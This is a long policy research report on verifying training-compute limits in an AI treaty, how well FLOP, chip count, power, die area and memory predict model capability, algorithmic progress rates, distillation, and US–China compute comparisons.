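#### Reinforcement learning and data from other models

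In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and then trains on the ones that score well. Producing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, compared with 6 for training on it. Suppose a model with 405 billion parameters generates 10 trillion tokens and trains on the best trillion. Generation uses 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP and training uses 2.4 × 10^24. The total exceeds 10^25 FLOP only if the treaty counts generation. Generation also looks like serving customers in both power readings and network traffic.

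Similar problems arise when a developer trains a small model on text written by a larger one. The small model's own training FLOP may be low, but its abilities depend partly on the compute that went into the larger model. The EU's AI Act counts compute used for pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning before release. A verifier applying that rule would have to identify which of a developer's workloads that look like ordinary serving had produced training data.

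#### Several stages

A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, stop, and pass it to another company that adds the same amount. Each run would be below a limit of 10^25 FLOP, but the model's training would have used 1.8 × 10^25 in total. A rule that counts FLOP across all runs closes this loophole if the verifier knows the model's history. Choi and colleagues point out that a developer could cheat by presenting an already trained model as the random starting point of a new run. They propose that the developer generate the starting point by an agreed procedure that the verifier can repeat.

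The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a separate, lower limit for post-training. An American executive order, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". A limit on floating-point operations alone would miss training that used integer arithmetic. Baker and colleagues avoid some of these definitions by covering any use of thousands of AI chips for several months. Cankaya argues that total training FLOP isn't enough to stop secret development, so a verifier should be able to identify every individual piece of AI work.

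### How much access each answer takes

The table lists what a verifier could learn at each level of access, assuming the methods work as well in practice as in their tests.

| Access | What the verifier could learn |
|---|---|
| None | A rough ceiling on training, based on estimated capacity |
| A sealed meter with quarter-hourly readings | A tighter ceiling for one site, if the chip type is known |
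| A meter with two readings a second | Whether large-scale training is probably under way |
| Current probes and recordings of permitted work | Which chips are training, and for how long |
| Training records, trusted computers for re-runs and a verified chip count | The FLOP of declared runs, and a limit on undeclared ones |

Only the last level can confirm compliance with a limit close to the most FLOP a site could perform. A ceiling may still be enough for a small site under a high limit. For example, the 10 MW site with B200s could not reach 10^27 FLOP in a month even at full speed with 8-bit numbers.

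Harack and colleagues think that, with serious effort, states could verify rules on AI development in data centers within a few years. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could evade the technical methods until research has advanced substantially. These views are compatible, since most of the experiments are from 2026 and used only a few chips. Until someone tests the methods on a large cluster, a government that wanted to know a rival's training FLOP would depend heavily on inspectors, staff interviews and any records the developer agreed to disclose.

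## How well training FLOP predicts model capability

Verifying training FLOP takes a lot of access, which is worth negotiating for only if FLOP is a good guide to what a model can do. Comparing the leading models of 2022 and 2026 doesn't settle whether it is. The 2026 models took far more compute to train and are far more capable, but over the same years chips also became faster, data centers grew, and developers found better algorithms and data. Anything that rose steadily during this period, such as developers' payrolls, would appear to predict capability.

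Suppose two developers each release one model a year, and one always has ten times as much compute as the other.

| Year | Developer with less compute | Developer with more compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10^24 FLOP, 50 points | 10^25 FLOP, 55 points |
| 2025 | 10^25 FLOP, 60 points | 10^26 FLOP, 65 points |
| 2026 | 10^26 FLOP, 70 points | 10^27 FLOP, 75 points |

Within one year, ten times more compute adds 5 points. Better methods add another 5 points a year at the same compute, as the two models with 10^25 FLOP show. But an analyst who ignored the dates and fitted one straight line through all six models would conclude that ten times more compute adds 8.6 points and that compute explains 94 percent of the variance in scores.

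A fairer test of how well compute predicts capability compares models released at about the same time, or uses a regression that controls for release date and developer. Epoch AI notes that capability correlates strongly with both compute and release date, so a sample that spans many years will show a stronger correlation between compute and capability than one that spans a few months.

### From scaling laws to benchmark scores

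The belief that compute predicts capability comes largely from scaling laws. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, falls smoothly as training compute grows. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind split the loss into three parts:

Loss = floor + A ÷ parameters^α + B ÷ tokens^β

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" fits a formula in which a model's loss is the sum of a fixed minimum, which no amount of training removes, and two terms that shrink as the model and its training data grow. The fitted exponents are about 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data, so a developer who uses 100 times more compute, by making both the model and its training data ten times larger, roughly halves the loss above that minimum.

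A scaling law holds for one combination of architecture, data and training method. It predicts loss rather than benchmark scores, which follow compute less regularly. On a typical benchmark, small models do no better than guessing, scores rise quickly among somewhat larger models, and the best models' scores level off near 100 percent. Analysts therefore often convert scores into log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, which rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute.

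A single benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, using a method from Ho, Denain and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They gave each model a number for capability and each benchmark a number for difficulty, then adjusted these numbers to best reproduce 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method uses no information about dates or compute, so any relationship between the index and compute comes from the benchmark scores. Its main simplification is to treat capability as one number. Anthropic's Claude models, for instance, do better on coding than their overall capability suggests, and worse on a test that uses images.

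### What the regressions find

Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, they measured the slope within three families of Llama models, because the models in each family were trained with the same methods. On average, ten times more compute raised capability by 0.39 units on their scale. The most capable models were improving by 0.55 units a year, so a tenfold increase in compute was worth about eight months of progress. This slope comes from only twelve models, all made by Meta. The slope for Llama 3.1 was 60 percent of the slope for Llama 2, and Ho and colleagues don't know why.

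*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) is the largest study to separate compute from other causes of capability. It analyzes the scores of 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It regresses the log-odds of each score on the model's training compute, release period and developer. Compute accounts for 32 percent of the variance, the developer for 14 percent and progress shared by the whole field for about 7 percent. The other 47 percent is unexplained.

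In this regression, ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.2, enough to raise a score from 50 to 69 percent. But even after the regression accounted for date and developer, major developers' models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th. On a mathematics benchmark, the gap was 186-fold.

Some of the unexplained variance probably comes from imprecise compute data. Many of the 809 models are modified versions of about 200 base models, and Mertens and colleagues usually had to assign each version its base model's compute. When they included only the 122 models from major developers, the share of variance explained by compute rose to 45 percent. But within that group, ten times more compute raised a score from 50 to about 75 percent for the smaller half of the models and only to about 61 percent for the larger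 half, which an agreement would mostly concern.

Mertens and colleagues also conclude that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. They compared the best model of their first period, Llama 2 70B, with the best of their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5's estimated compute is almost 5,000 times Llama 2 70B's, which predicts a larger improvement than the one that occurred. But OpenAI has never published GPT-4.5's compute, and the study's figure of 10^27.6 FLOP is a website's estimate. If that estimate is ten times too high, compute would account for only 2.1 points of the 2.5-point rise in log-odds. A repeat of the analysis without that website's estimates still found compute to be the largest cause of frontier progress. The main analysis also excluded the ten reasoning models in the data, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models now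 dominate the frontier, and when the ten were included, frontier progress depended less on compute.

A newer study, *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), does include reasoning models. Zhu used a leaderboard snapshot from July 2026 to look for a common factor in the scores of 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks. Release date alone explains about half the variance in that factor. Zhu had compute figures for only 58 models, and among these, compute explained little beyond what release date already did. This doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering, because later models tend to be larger and the analysis may attribute some of compute's effect to release date, the reverse of the error in the invented example.

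Zhu also tried to predict scores on four benchmarks of paid or practical work. Release timing and scale explained 46 percent of the variance, and a model's average score on the other benchmarks explained 77 percent. Running a few tests on a model is therefore much more informative than knowing its release timing and scale.

For an agreement, the best model at a given level of compute may matter more than the average one. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the 98th percentile of scores at each level of pre-training compute. This is close to the best score developers have achieved with that much compute, and it is less sensitive to a single outlier than the maximum is. The estimate covers only models with published results, so a secret project could exceed it.

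Together, these studies suggest that training FLOP distinguishes generations of models fairly well but poorly predicts which of two contemporary models is better when their compute differs by less than about a factor of ten.

### How a fixed limit ages

If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year, then after t years a compute limit set today will allow capabilities that would take g^t times as much compute with today's methods.

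Researchers disagree widely about g, the factor by which the compute needed for a given performance falls each year. An older study of models from 2012 to 2023 found that this compute halved every 8.4 months, which makes g about 2.7. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also cites an estimate of 3.2 (90 percent interval 1.5 to 6.8), based on the falling price of running open models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4 in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The shared progress in Mertens and colleagues' regression implies a g of a little over 3.

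Some recent estimates are much higher. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is 6× per year, with a range of 1× to 50× depending mainly on which Llama family supplies the slope. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked how the least compute used to reach each level of capability fell between 2023 and 2025. It estimated 16× or 60× per year, depending on how it combined the levels, and forecast 20× for the following year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives a best guess of 10× per year, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 50×.

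| Annual factor g | Basis | A fixed limit permits after 3 years | Time until a 10^25 limit permits what takes 10^27 today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end of Ho's interval | 8 times as much | 6.6 years |
| 3 | Older studies | 27 times | 4.2 years |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 216 times | 2.6 years |
| 10 | Ho's best guess | 1,000 times | 2 years |
| 20 | MIRI's forecast | 8,000 times | 18 months |
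| 50 | High end of Ho's interval | 125,000 times | 14 months |

If the training compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 10 a year, negotiators would have to lower a limit of 10^25 FLOP to 10^23 FLOP after two years to keep it equally strict. A cluster of 100 H100s would fit in a shipping container and, at 40 percent utilization, could exceed 10^23 FLOP in a month. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if progress continued until a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

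There are good reasons not to extend the higher rates far into the future. Ho points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a factor of 10 a year would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. The two designs don't look different enough to explain such a large gain. Many of the estimates also assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. According to Ho, the economist Parker Whitfill has shown that this assumption could bias the estimates in either direction, and that the growth rate in one of Ho's own studies might be as much as nine times too high.

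Algorithmic progress may also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the older LSTM. According to Ho, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000, though that scale is five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment. If much of the measured progress comes from running a few good ideas at ever larger scale, an agreement that stopped training runs from growing would also make its own limit go out of date more slowly. Ho thinks better data has been at least as important, and a cap on FLOP might do less to slow improvements in data.

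### Why some models beat the trend

#### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute when European officials drafted the AI Act, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now rely much more on later stages, especially reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason.

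OpenAI's GPT-5 is the clearest example of a model that scores higher than its training compute would predict. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a September 2025 analysis that concluded that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had put more post-training into a smaller model. On Ho and colleagues' scale, however, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. At the average slope from the Llama families, a gap that large would take about 28 times more compute. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of post-training, because GPT-5's score comes from its high-effort setting, which also uses more computation per answer.

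The effect appears across the field. Epoch AI finds that since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, while the highest score among non-reasoning models has risen by only 6 points a year.

#### More computation at answer time

Reasoning models do better when they generate more text before answering, and training FLOP doesn't include that computation. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) reproduces a chart from ARC Prize showing that performance on its visual puzzle benchmark kept improving as the computation used to answer rose 10,000-fold. Ord also says that many techniques for using more computation at this stage eventually stop helping.

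An owner needs many chips to exploit this on a large scale. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters per token, performs two operations per parameter, and normally writes 1,000 tokens per answer. A normal answer then takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP, and one with 10,000 times more computation takes 2 × 10^18. A cluster of 10,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization could produce two of these larger answers a second, which is far too few for a public chatbot but could be enough for a weapons laboratory.

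#### Distillation

Distillation now loosely means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In the main example in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), DeepSeek used the outputs of its R1 model to train smaller Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, R1 scored 71.5 percent, the distilled 32-billion-parameter model 62.1 percent and the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model 33.8 percent. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed severalfold on this test and by several orders of magnitude on a mathematics test. It expects a severalfold reduction over a broad range of tasks.

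The extra training takes very little compute. Epoch AI says distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens. By the usual formula, training a 32-billion-parameter model on that many tokens takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's table, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow 10^23 FLOP for post-training, more than a hundred times as much.

Distilled reasoning models take more compute to run because they write out long chains of reasoning. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) counted both training and inference FLOP and compared reasoning distillation with ordinary instruction training on the same inputs. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, distilled reasoning models still gave the best accuracy for the compute. The study didn't test larger models.

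#### Better data

*Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) found that Microsoft's Phi-4 outperformed older models with the same training compute on two benchmarks. Microsoft trains its Phi models largely on synthetic text. In Mertens and colleagues' regression, Microsoft is also among the most compute-efficient developers, and a typical small developer would need 60 times more compute to match its performance. The effects of good data and distillation are hard to separate here, because a stronger model usually writes the synthetic text. High benchmark scores may also partly reflect training data chosen to resemble the benchmark.

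### How much Chinese models owe to distillation

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, and never by more than fourteen. Their developers have much less compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined.

American companies attribute much of China's progress to distillation. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports Anthropic's view that Chinese rivals are rapidly closing the gap by distilling American models without permission. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this. In November, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that Chinese organizations use increasingly sophisticated ways to train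 on American models' output (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry calls the American allegations groundless. But the ministry also describes distillation as a common and neutral practice that American companies use too. It therefore seems to dispute the scale and legality of Chinese companies' distillation more than whether it happens.

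Distillation probably helps Chinese developers, but the lag can be largely explained without it. Ho and colleagues' average slope implies that a developer with a tenth of the compute and equally good methods would trail by about eight months (six to ten, depending on the Llama family), which is close to the actual lag of seven months. Epoch AI also suspects that the gap in capability has stayed steady because the gap in compute has. However, the lag could also result from weaker Chinese methods with distillation making up the difference, and the available data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

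Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces a tenfold compute disadvantage severalfold but doesn't eliminate it. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times as many as it takes to distill R1. But a distilled model seems to need its own large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well in many settings, and American companies could keep their best models private.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, want analysts to ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. If Chinese developers depend heavily on American models, their progress would slow as well. If their capability is mostly homegrown, they would catch up. For a treaty that caps both sides, the same distinction determines how much a cap on American training would restrain China before anyone checked a Chinese data center.

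### A first filter or a prohibition

Heim and Koessler made the best-known case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that training compute correlates with capability and risk, that developers can calculate it before training, and that outsiders can check it. They recommended using it as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer examination. The precautions required of a developer would then depend on other evidence, such as tests of the finished model.

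Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, objected the same year that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her as calling fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The case against fixed thresholds has since become stronger, mainly because of reasoning models. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing threshold regime applies to training compute, and none imposes obligations based on the compute used to answer queries. It also cites four ways to build a frontier-level model below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute to answer queries.

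Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that a filter doesn't need to be precise, because the mistakes of a threshold low enough to catch most dangerous models would mostly be unnecessary tests on harmless ones. *Beyond Training* still describes thresholds as useful for initial screening. Ord suggests a possible fix with two thresholds, such as 10^26 FLOP of pre-training for ordinary models and 10^24 for models whose post-training lets them benefit from long computation at answer time. Adding answer-time FLOP to the training total would work badly, because a harmless but popular chatbot would eventually exceed any limit.

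This reply is much weaker for a treaty that prohibits training above a limit, because no second stage corrects the errors. Suppose that a typical model needs 10^26 FLOP to reach some dangerous capability. If the 41-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues measured is symmetrical, about one model in ten would reach it with 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP or less. To stop nine models in ten, the limit would have to be no more than a sixth of the typical figure, and it would also stop many harmless models. An agreement could combine the two approaches by prohibiting training above a high limit and requiring tests for every model above a much lower one.

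### What developers still disclose

Outsiders know least about the training compute of the most capable models. Developers of open models often publish parameter and training token counts, which anyone can use to calculate pre-training FLOP. Leading American companies generally publish neither for their best models. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that its FLOP data is much more limited for closed models, especially recent ones. Denain's trend lines also exclude OpenAI's o1 and many other top performers because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them.

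Disclosure is patchy even for open models. Mertens and colleagues used a leaderboard of more than 4,000 models, but found the training data size for only 291 after searching model pages, papers and databases. Most developers don't give separate figures for pre-training and fine-tuning, and Ho says there is too little public data on post-training compute to estimate a reliable trend.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when a model reaches 10^25 FLOP, but not to publish the figure. Regulators may therefore soon have better data than researchers do. A treaty could also require developers to report each model's test results and its FLOP separately for pre-training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data. Negotiators would then have a better basis for choosing g than the current range of 2 to 50.

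## How well chip count, power, die area and memory predict capability

Training FLOP measures the computation used to train one model, whereas chip count, power, die area and memory measure an owner's total resources, which can be divided among many uses. These hardware totals are therefore likely to predict a model's capability less well than training FLOP does, but they may better predict other things that worry a rival, such as how many copies of a model a country can run.

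### From a stock of chips to a model

Some chips that have been sold aren't running yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were operating if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six.

Many of the working chips are used for things other than frontier AI. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine learning compute in 2025 went to its cloud business, which rents chips to outsiders and also serves Google's own Gemini models to companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that 46 percent of Google's operating chips supported its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, with a 90 percent interval of 32 to 67 percent. Meta's laboratory had about half of Meta's chips, because the company also uses them to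 choose which posts and advertisements to show.

Each laboratory then splits its share between customers and research, and outsiders can't assume that the split is fixed. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training that year and about $2.7 billion on serving customers. In the second quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion, more than twice its revenue for all of 2025, as reported by Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Despite this growth, Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, estimates that serving took less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026.

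Even the compute used for research goes mostly to experiments and synthetic data. Epoch AI estimates that the final training runs of OpenAI's released models used only about 10 percent of its research compute in 2024.

The shares of compute that go to research and to final training runs make a large difference. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Running for a year at 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilization, they could perform 2.2 × 10^28 FLOP. If half of that went to research, and a tenth of the research compute went to final training runs, those runs would get 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP. OpenAI could in principle put 20 times as much into one model by dropping all other work. At the average slope that Ho and colleagues measured, that would equal about eleven months of progress, with no change in chip count, power, die area or memory.

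### Five American developers

The table compares Epoch AI's estimates of computing capacity with its informal judgment, in May 2026, of who was ahead in agentic coding (programming tasks that a model carries out largely by itself). Models available that spring would have depended on roughly the hardware their developers had at the start of 2026.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90 percent interval | Standing in May 2026 |
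|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Top two in coding |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Behind the top two |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Top two in coding |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Trying to catch up |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 million | 0.59 to 0.79 million | Not ranked |

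These judgments put OpenAI and Anthropic each ahead of DeepMind and Meta, which gives four comparisons. Ranking the companies by computing capacity gets three of them right but wrongly puts DeepMind ahead of Anthropic. Random guessing would do at least that well about a third of the time. The capacity estimates' intervals also overlap so much that DeepMind may have had more compute than OpenAI, in which case only two of the four comparisons would be right. This is therefore very weak evidence that capacity predicts capability among the leaders, and coding is only one part of capability.

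A ranking by chips owned would predict capability much worse. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, so they would come last, although they led in coding. Google, which owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, would come first.

Capability can also determine who gets the hardware. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, largely because customers wanted its models for coding, and it used the income to secure more compute. In May it agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, with about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Control of the chips passed from xAI to Anthropic, but satellite images would have shown the same buildings, and meter readings might have shown a similar load. In later years, compute and capability might correlate strongly, partly because successful developers can afford more chips.

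By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were probably much closer in capacity. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. OpenAI's president testified that his company would spend about $50 billion in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. At that rate, Anthropic's third-quarter spending would be about 80 percent of OpenAI's, up from 42 percent in 2025. Some forecasters expect each company to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. If they are right, the two companies are too close in capacity for a comparison between them to show whether capacity predicts capability.

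Public models also give an incomplete ranking, because leading laboratories have stronger ones they haven't released. A developer that waits longer before releasing a model will look less capable for its compute than it is.

### The United States and China

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 71 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI counted 1.12 million for Chinese owners, or about 1.8 million with its estimate of smuggled chips. The five companies had between 8 and 13 times as much compute as all Chinese owners combined. Including other American owners would raise the ratio, and counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would lower it.

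At Ho and colleagues' slope, that ratio would predict a lag of roughly eight to nine months, a little more than Epoch AI's seven-month average for Chinese models. Two narrower comparisons also show shorter lags than predicted. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. Egan (2025) points out in *Global Compute and National Security* that DeepSeek's R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 and was released a little over four months later.

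The match is fairly good, but it covers only one pair of countries, and distillation or rented chips could be hiding a larger effect of hardware. Estimating compute from the lag is also very imprecise, so a government that knew the lag exactly would still know little about its rival's hardware. At the same slope, a four-month lag would imply that the United States had 3 times China's compute, and the fourteen-month maximum that Epoch AI has recorded would imply 44 times.

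Egan expected the gap to widen as export controls took hold. The 2026 figure for cyber capabilities doesn't show it widening, although it covers one field and may miss closed Chinese models. Revenue differs far more than model quality does. Epoch AI reports that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Prices and markets affect revenue too, but a company needs chips to serve paying customers, so revenue should follow hardware more closely than benchmark scores do.

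### How the choice of metric changes the ranking

The next table compares three hypothetical clusters of current chips. Its power and speed figures come from the conversion of megawatts into chips. It assumes that each B200 has about 1,600 square millimetres of logic silicon and 192 GB of HBM, and it uses the 144 GB version of the Ascend 950DT.

| Cluster | IT power | Logic die area | HBM | H100-equivalents |
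|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 Nvidia B200s | 124 MW | 96 m² | 11,500 TB | 153,000 |
| 80,000 Huawei Ascend 910Cs | 110 MW | 106 m² | 10,200 TB | 62,000 |
| 100,000 Huawei Ascend 950DTs | 178 MW | 80 m² | 14,400 TB | 46,000 |

The 950DT cluster ranks first by chip count, power and memory, and the 910C cluster ranks first by die area. None of the four metrics ranks the B200 cluster first, although it provides more computing capacity than the other two combined. The cluster sizes were chosen to produce this result, and the metrics would be less misleading if all three clusters had the same number of chips.

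A fairer way to compare the metrics is by how much computing capacity per unit varies between chips. Between the best and worst of these three chips, capacity per chip differs by a factor of 5.5, capacity per megawatt by 4.8, capacity per terabyte of memory by 4.2 and capacity per square metre of silicon by 2.8. Die area is the best predictor in this comparison because adding arithmetic units takes more silicon, but it doesn't account for gains from newer manufacturing processes.

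Power predicts computing capacity much better within the American fleet. Epoch AI estimates about 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt for OpenAI's mix of Nvidia chips, 1,009 for Google's TPUs and 754 for Amazon's Trainium2. When it raised the assumed Trainium2 share of Anthropic's power from 20 to 80 percent, its estimate of Anthropic's computing capacity fell by only 15 percent. Chip count would be a poor substitute because Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and their speeds differ. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), a Google TPUv7 is as fast as 2.3 H100s, while a Trainium2 is about two thirds as fast as one H100.

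Data centers can rank differently by power than by computing capacity. Amazon's New Carlisle campus has the most IT power in Epoch AI's database, at 1,037 MW, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946 MW. But Colossus 2 has the most computing capacity, with 1.11 million H100-equivalents to New Carlisle's 818,000, and Stargate Abilene also has more than New Carlisle.

Power also becomes a less accurate measure of compute over time, because newer chips do more work per watt. In the two years to the end of 2025, OpenAI's power capacity grew about 9.5-fold, from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts, while its compute, measured in H100-equivalents, grew about 17-fold. A rival tracking only power would have missed almost half of the growth in compute.

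The choice of metric may matter less for predicting the quality of the best model than the size of these errors suggests. On Ho and colleagues' slope, a 5.5-fold error in computing capacity corresponds to about six months of progress, and a 2.8-fold error to about four. Both are less than the eleven months OpenAI could theoretically gain by using its whole fleet for one model.

### Agents and memory

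Hardware affects how much AI a country can use more directly than it affects model quality. Quality rises with the logarithm of compute, while the number of copies of a model that can run at once rises roughly in proportion to the hardware. With ten times as much hardware, a country might gain the equivalent of about eight months of progress in model quality, but it could run ten times as many AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision).

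Whether arithmetic or memory limits that number depends on how long each task is. For example, four servers with a total of 32 H100s have 2,560 GB of memory. One copy of Llama 3.1 405B at 16-bit precision takes up 810 GB, leaving 1,750 GB for intermediate results, which take up about half a megabyte for every token the model has read or written.

An agent with 100,000 tokens in context needs about 52 GB, so the memory can hold 33 agents. At an assumed 10 percent utilization, the chips could produce about 3,950 tokens a second, enough for 79 agents writing 50 tokens a second each, so memory is the tighter limit. If each agent kept only 10,000 tokens in context, the memory could hold more than 300, and computing speed would be the tighter limit.

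At the longer length, a million H100s could run about a million such agents. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because newer models often store much less per token, but it shows why negotiators concerned about large numbers of agents might want an agreement to count memory. They would need to consider the memory's speed as well as its capacity, since slower memory, such as that in Huawei's 950PR, would make each agent write more slowly.

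### Experiments and the largest possible run

A developer's total research compute may also be a better measure of its progress than the compute used to train its latest model. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop when experiments are included, because OpenAI's spending on research compute was growing from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A laboratory with more chips can test more ideas at once or test them at a larger scale. But a follower doesn't need to repeat all the failed experiments, so a cap on hardware might slow discovery at the frontier more than it slows imitation.

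A hardware total can also give an upper limit on the compute used in a single training run. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) imagined the American government pooling private compute and spending the same share of national income as the Apollo program did at its peak, or about $244 billion a year. They calculated that the project could gather 27 million H100-equivalents and complete a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, about 500 times the largest run then known. The chip count is consistent with the size of the run, since 27 million H100s at 8-bit precision and 40 percent utilization would perform 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days.

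The chip forecast now looks too low. If the five big American companies still own 71 percent of a world total of 45 to 60 million H100-equivalents, they have 32 to 43 million, a year ahead of the forecast and without a national project. Private spending explains much of this. Epoch AI expected worldwide investment in AI chips and data centers to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026.

The power forecast was also too low, and that error matters more for a training run at a single site. Berg and Ho estimated that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, partly because they assumed that a chip at 40 percent utilization draws 40 percent of its full power. But a chip still draws substantial power while it waits for data. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 23 gigawatts of IT power, about 50 percent more than the 15.1 gigawatts at all 96 sites that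 Epoch AI covered. More efficient chips would need less, but a project of that size would almost certainly have to spread its training over many sites.

Nobody has pooled the chips either. On the same assumptions, Colossus 2 by itself could perform about 7.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, a twenty-sixth of Berg and Ho's figure. Anthropic expects training one frontier model to take gigawatts of power soon, so developers may close some of that gap. Berg and Ho caution that a very large run needs smaller trial runs first, which cause a delay that more chips can't fully eliminate.

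Pooling chips could also change the comparison with China. If China used all of its estimated 1.8 million H100-equivalents for one training run, it could perform about 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, more than the largest American site could. This is an extreme case, because Chinese companies would have to stop serving their customers and make several kinds of Nvidia and Huawei chips work together across the country. But a country with a tenth of its rival's hardware could attempt a larger run than its rival if the rival's chips remained divided among competing companies.
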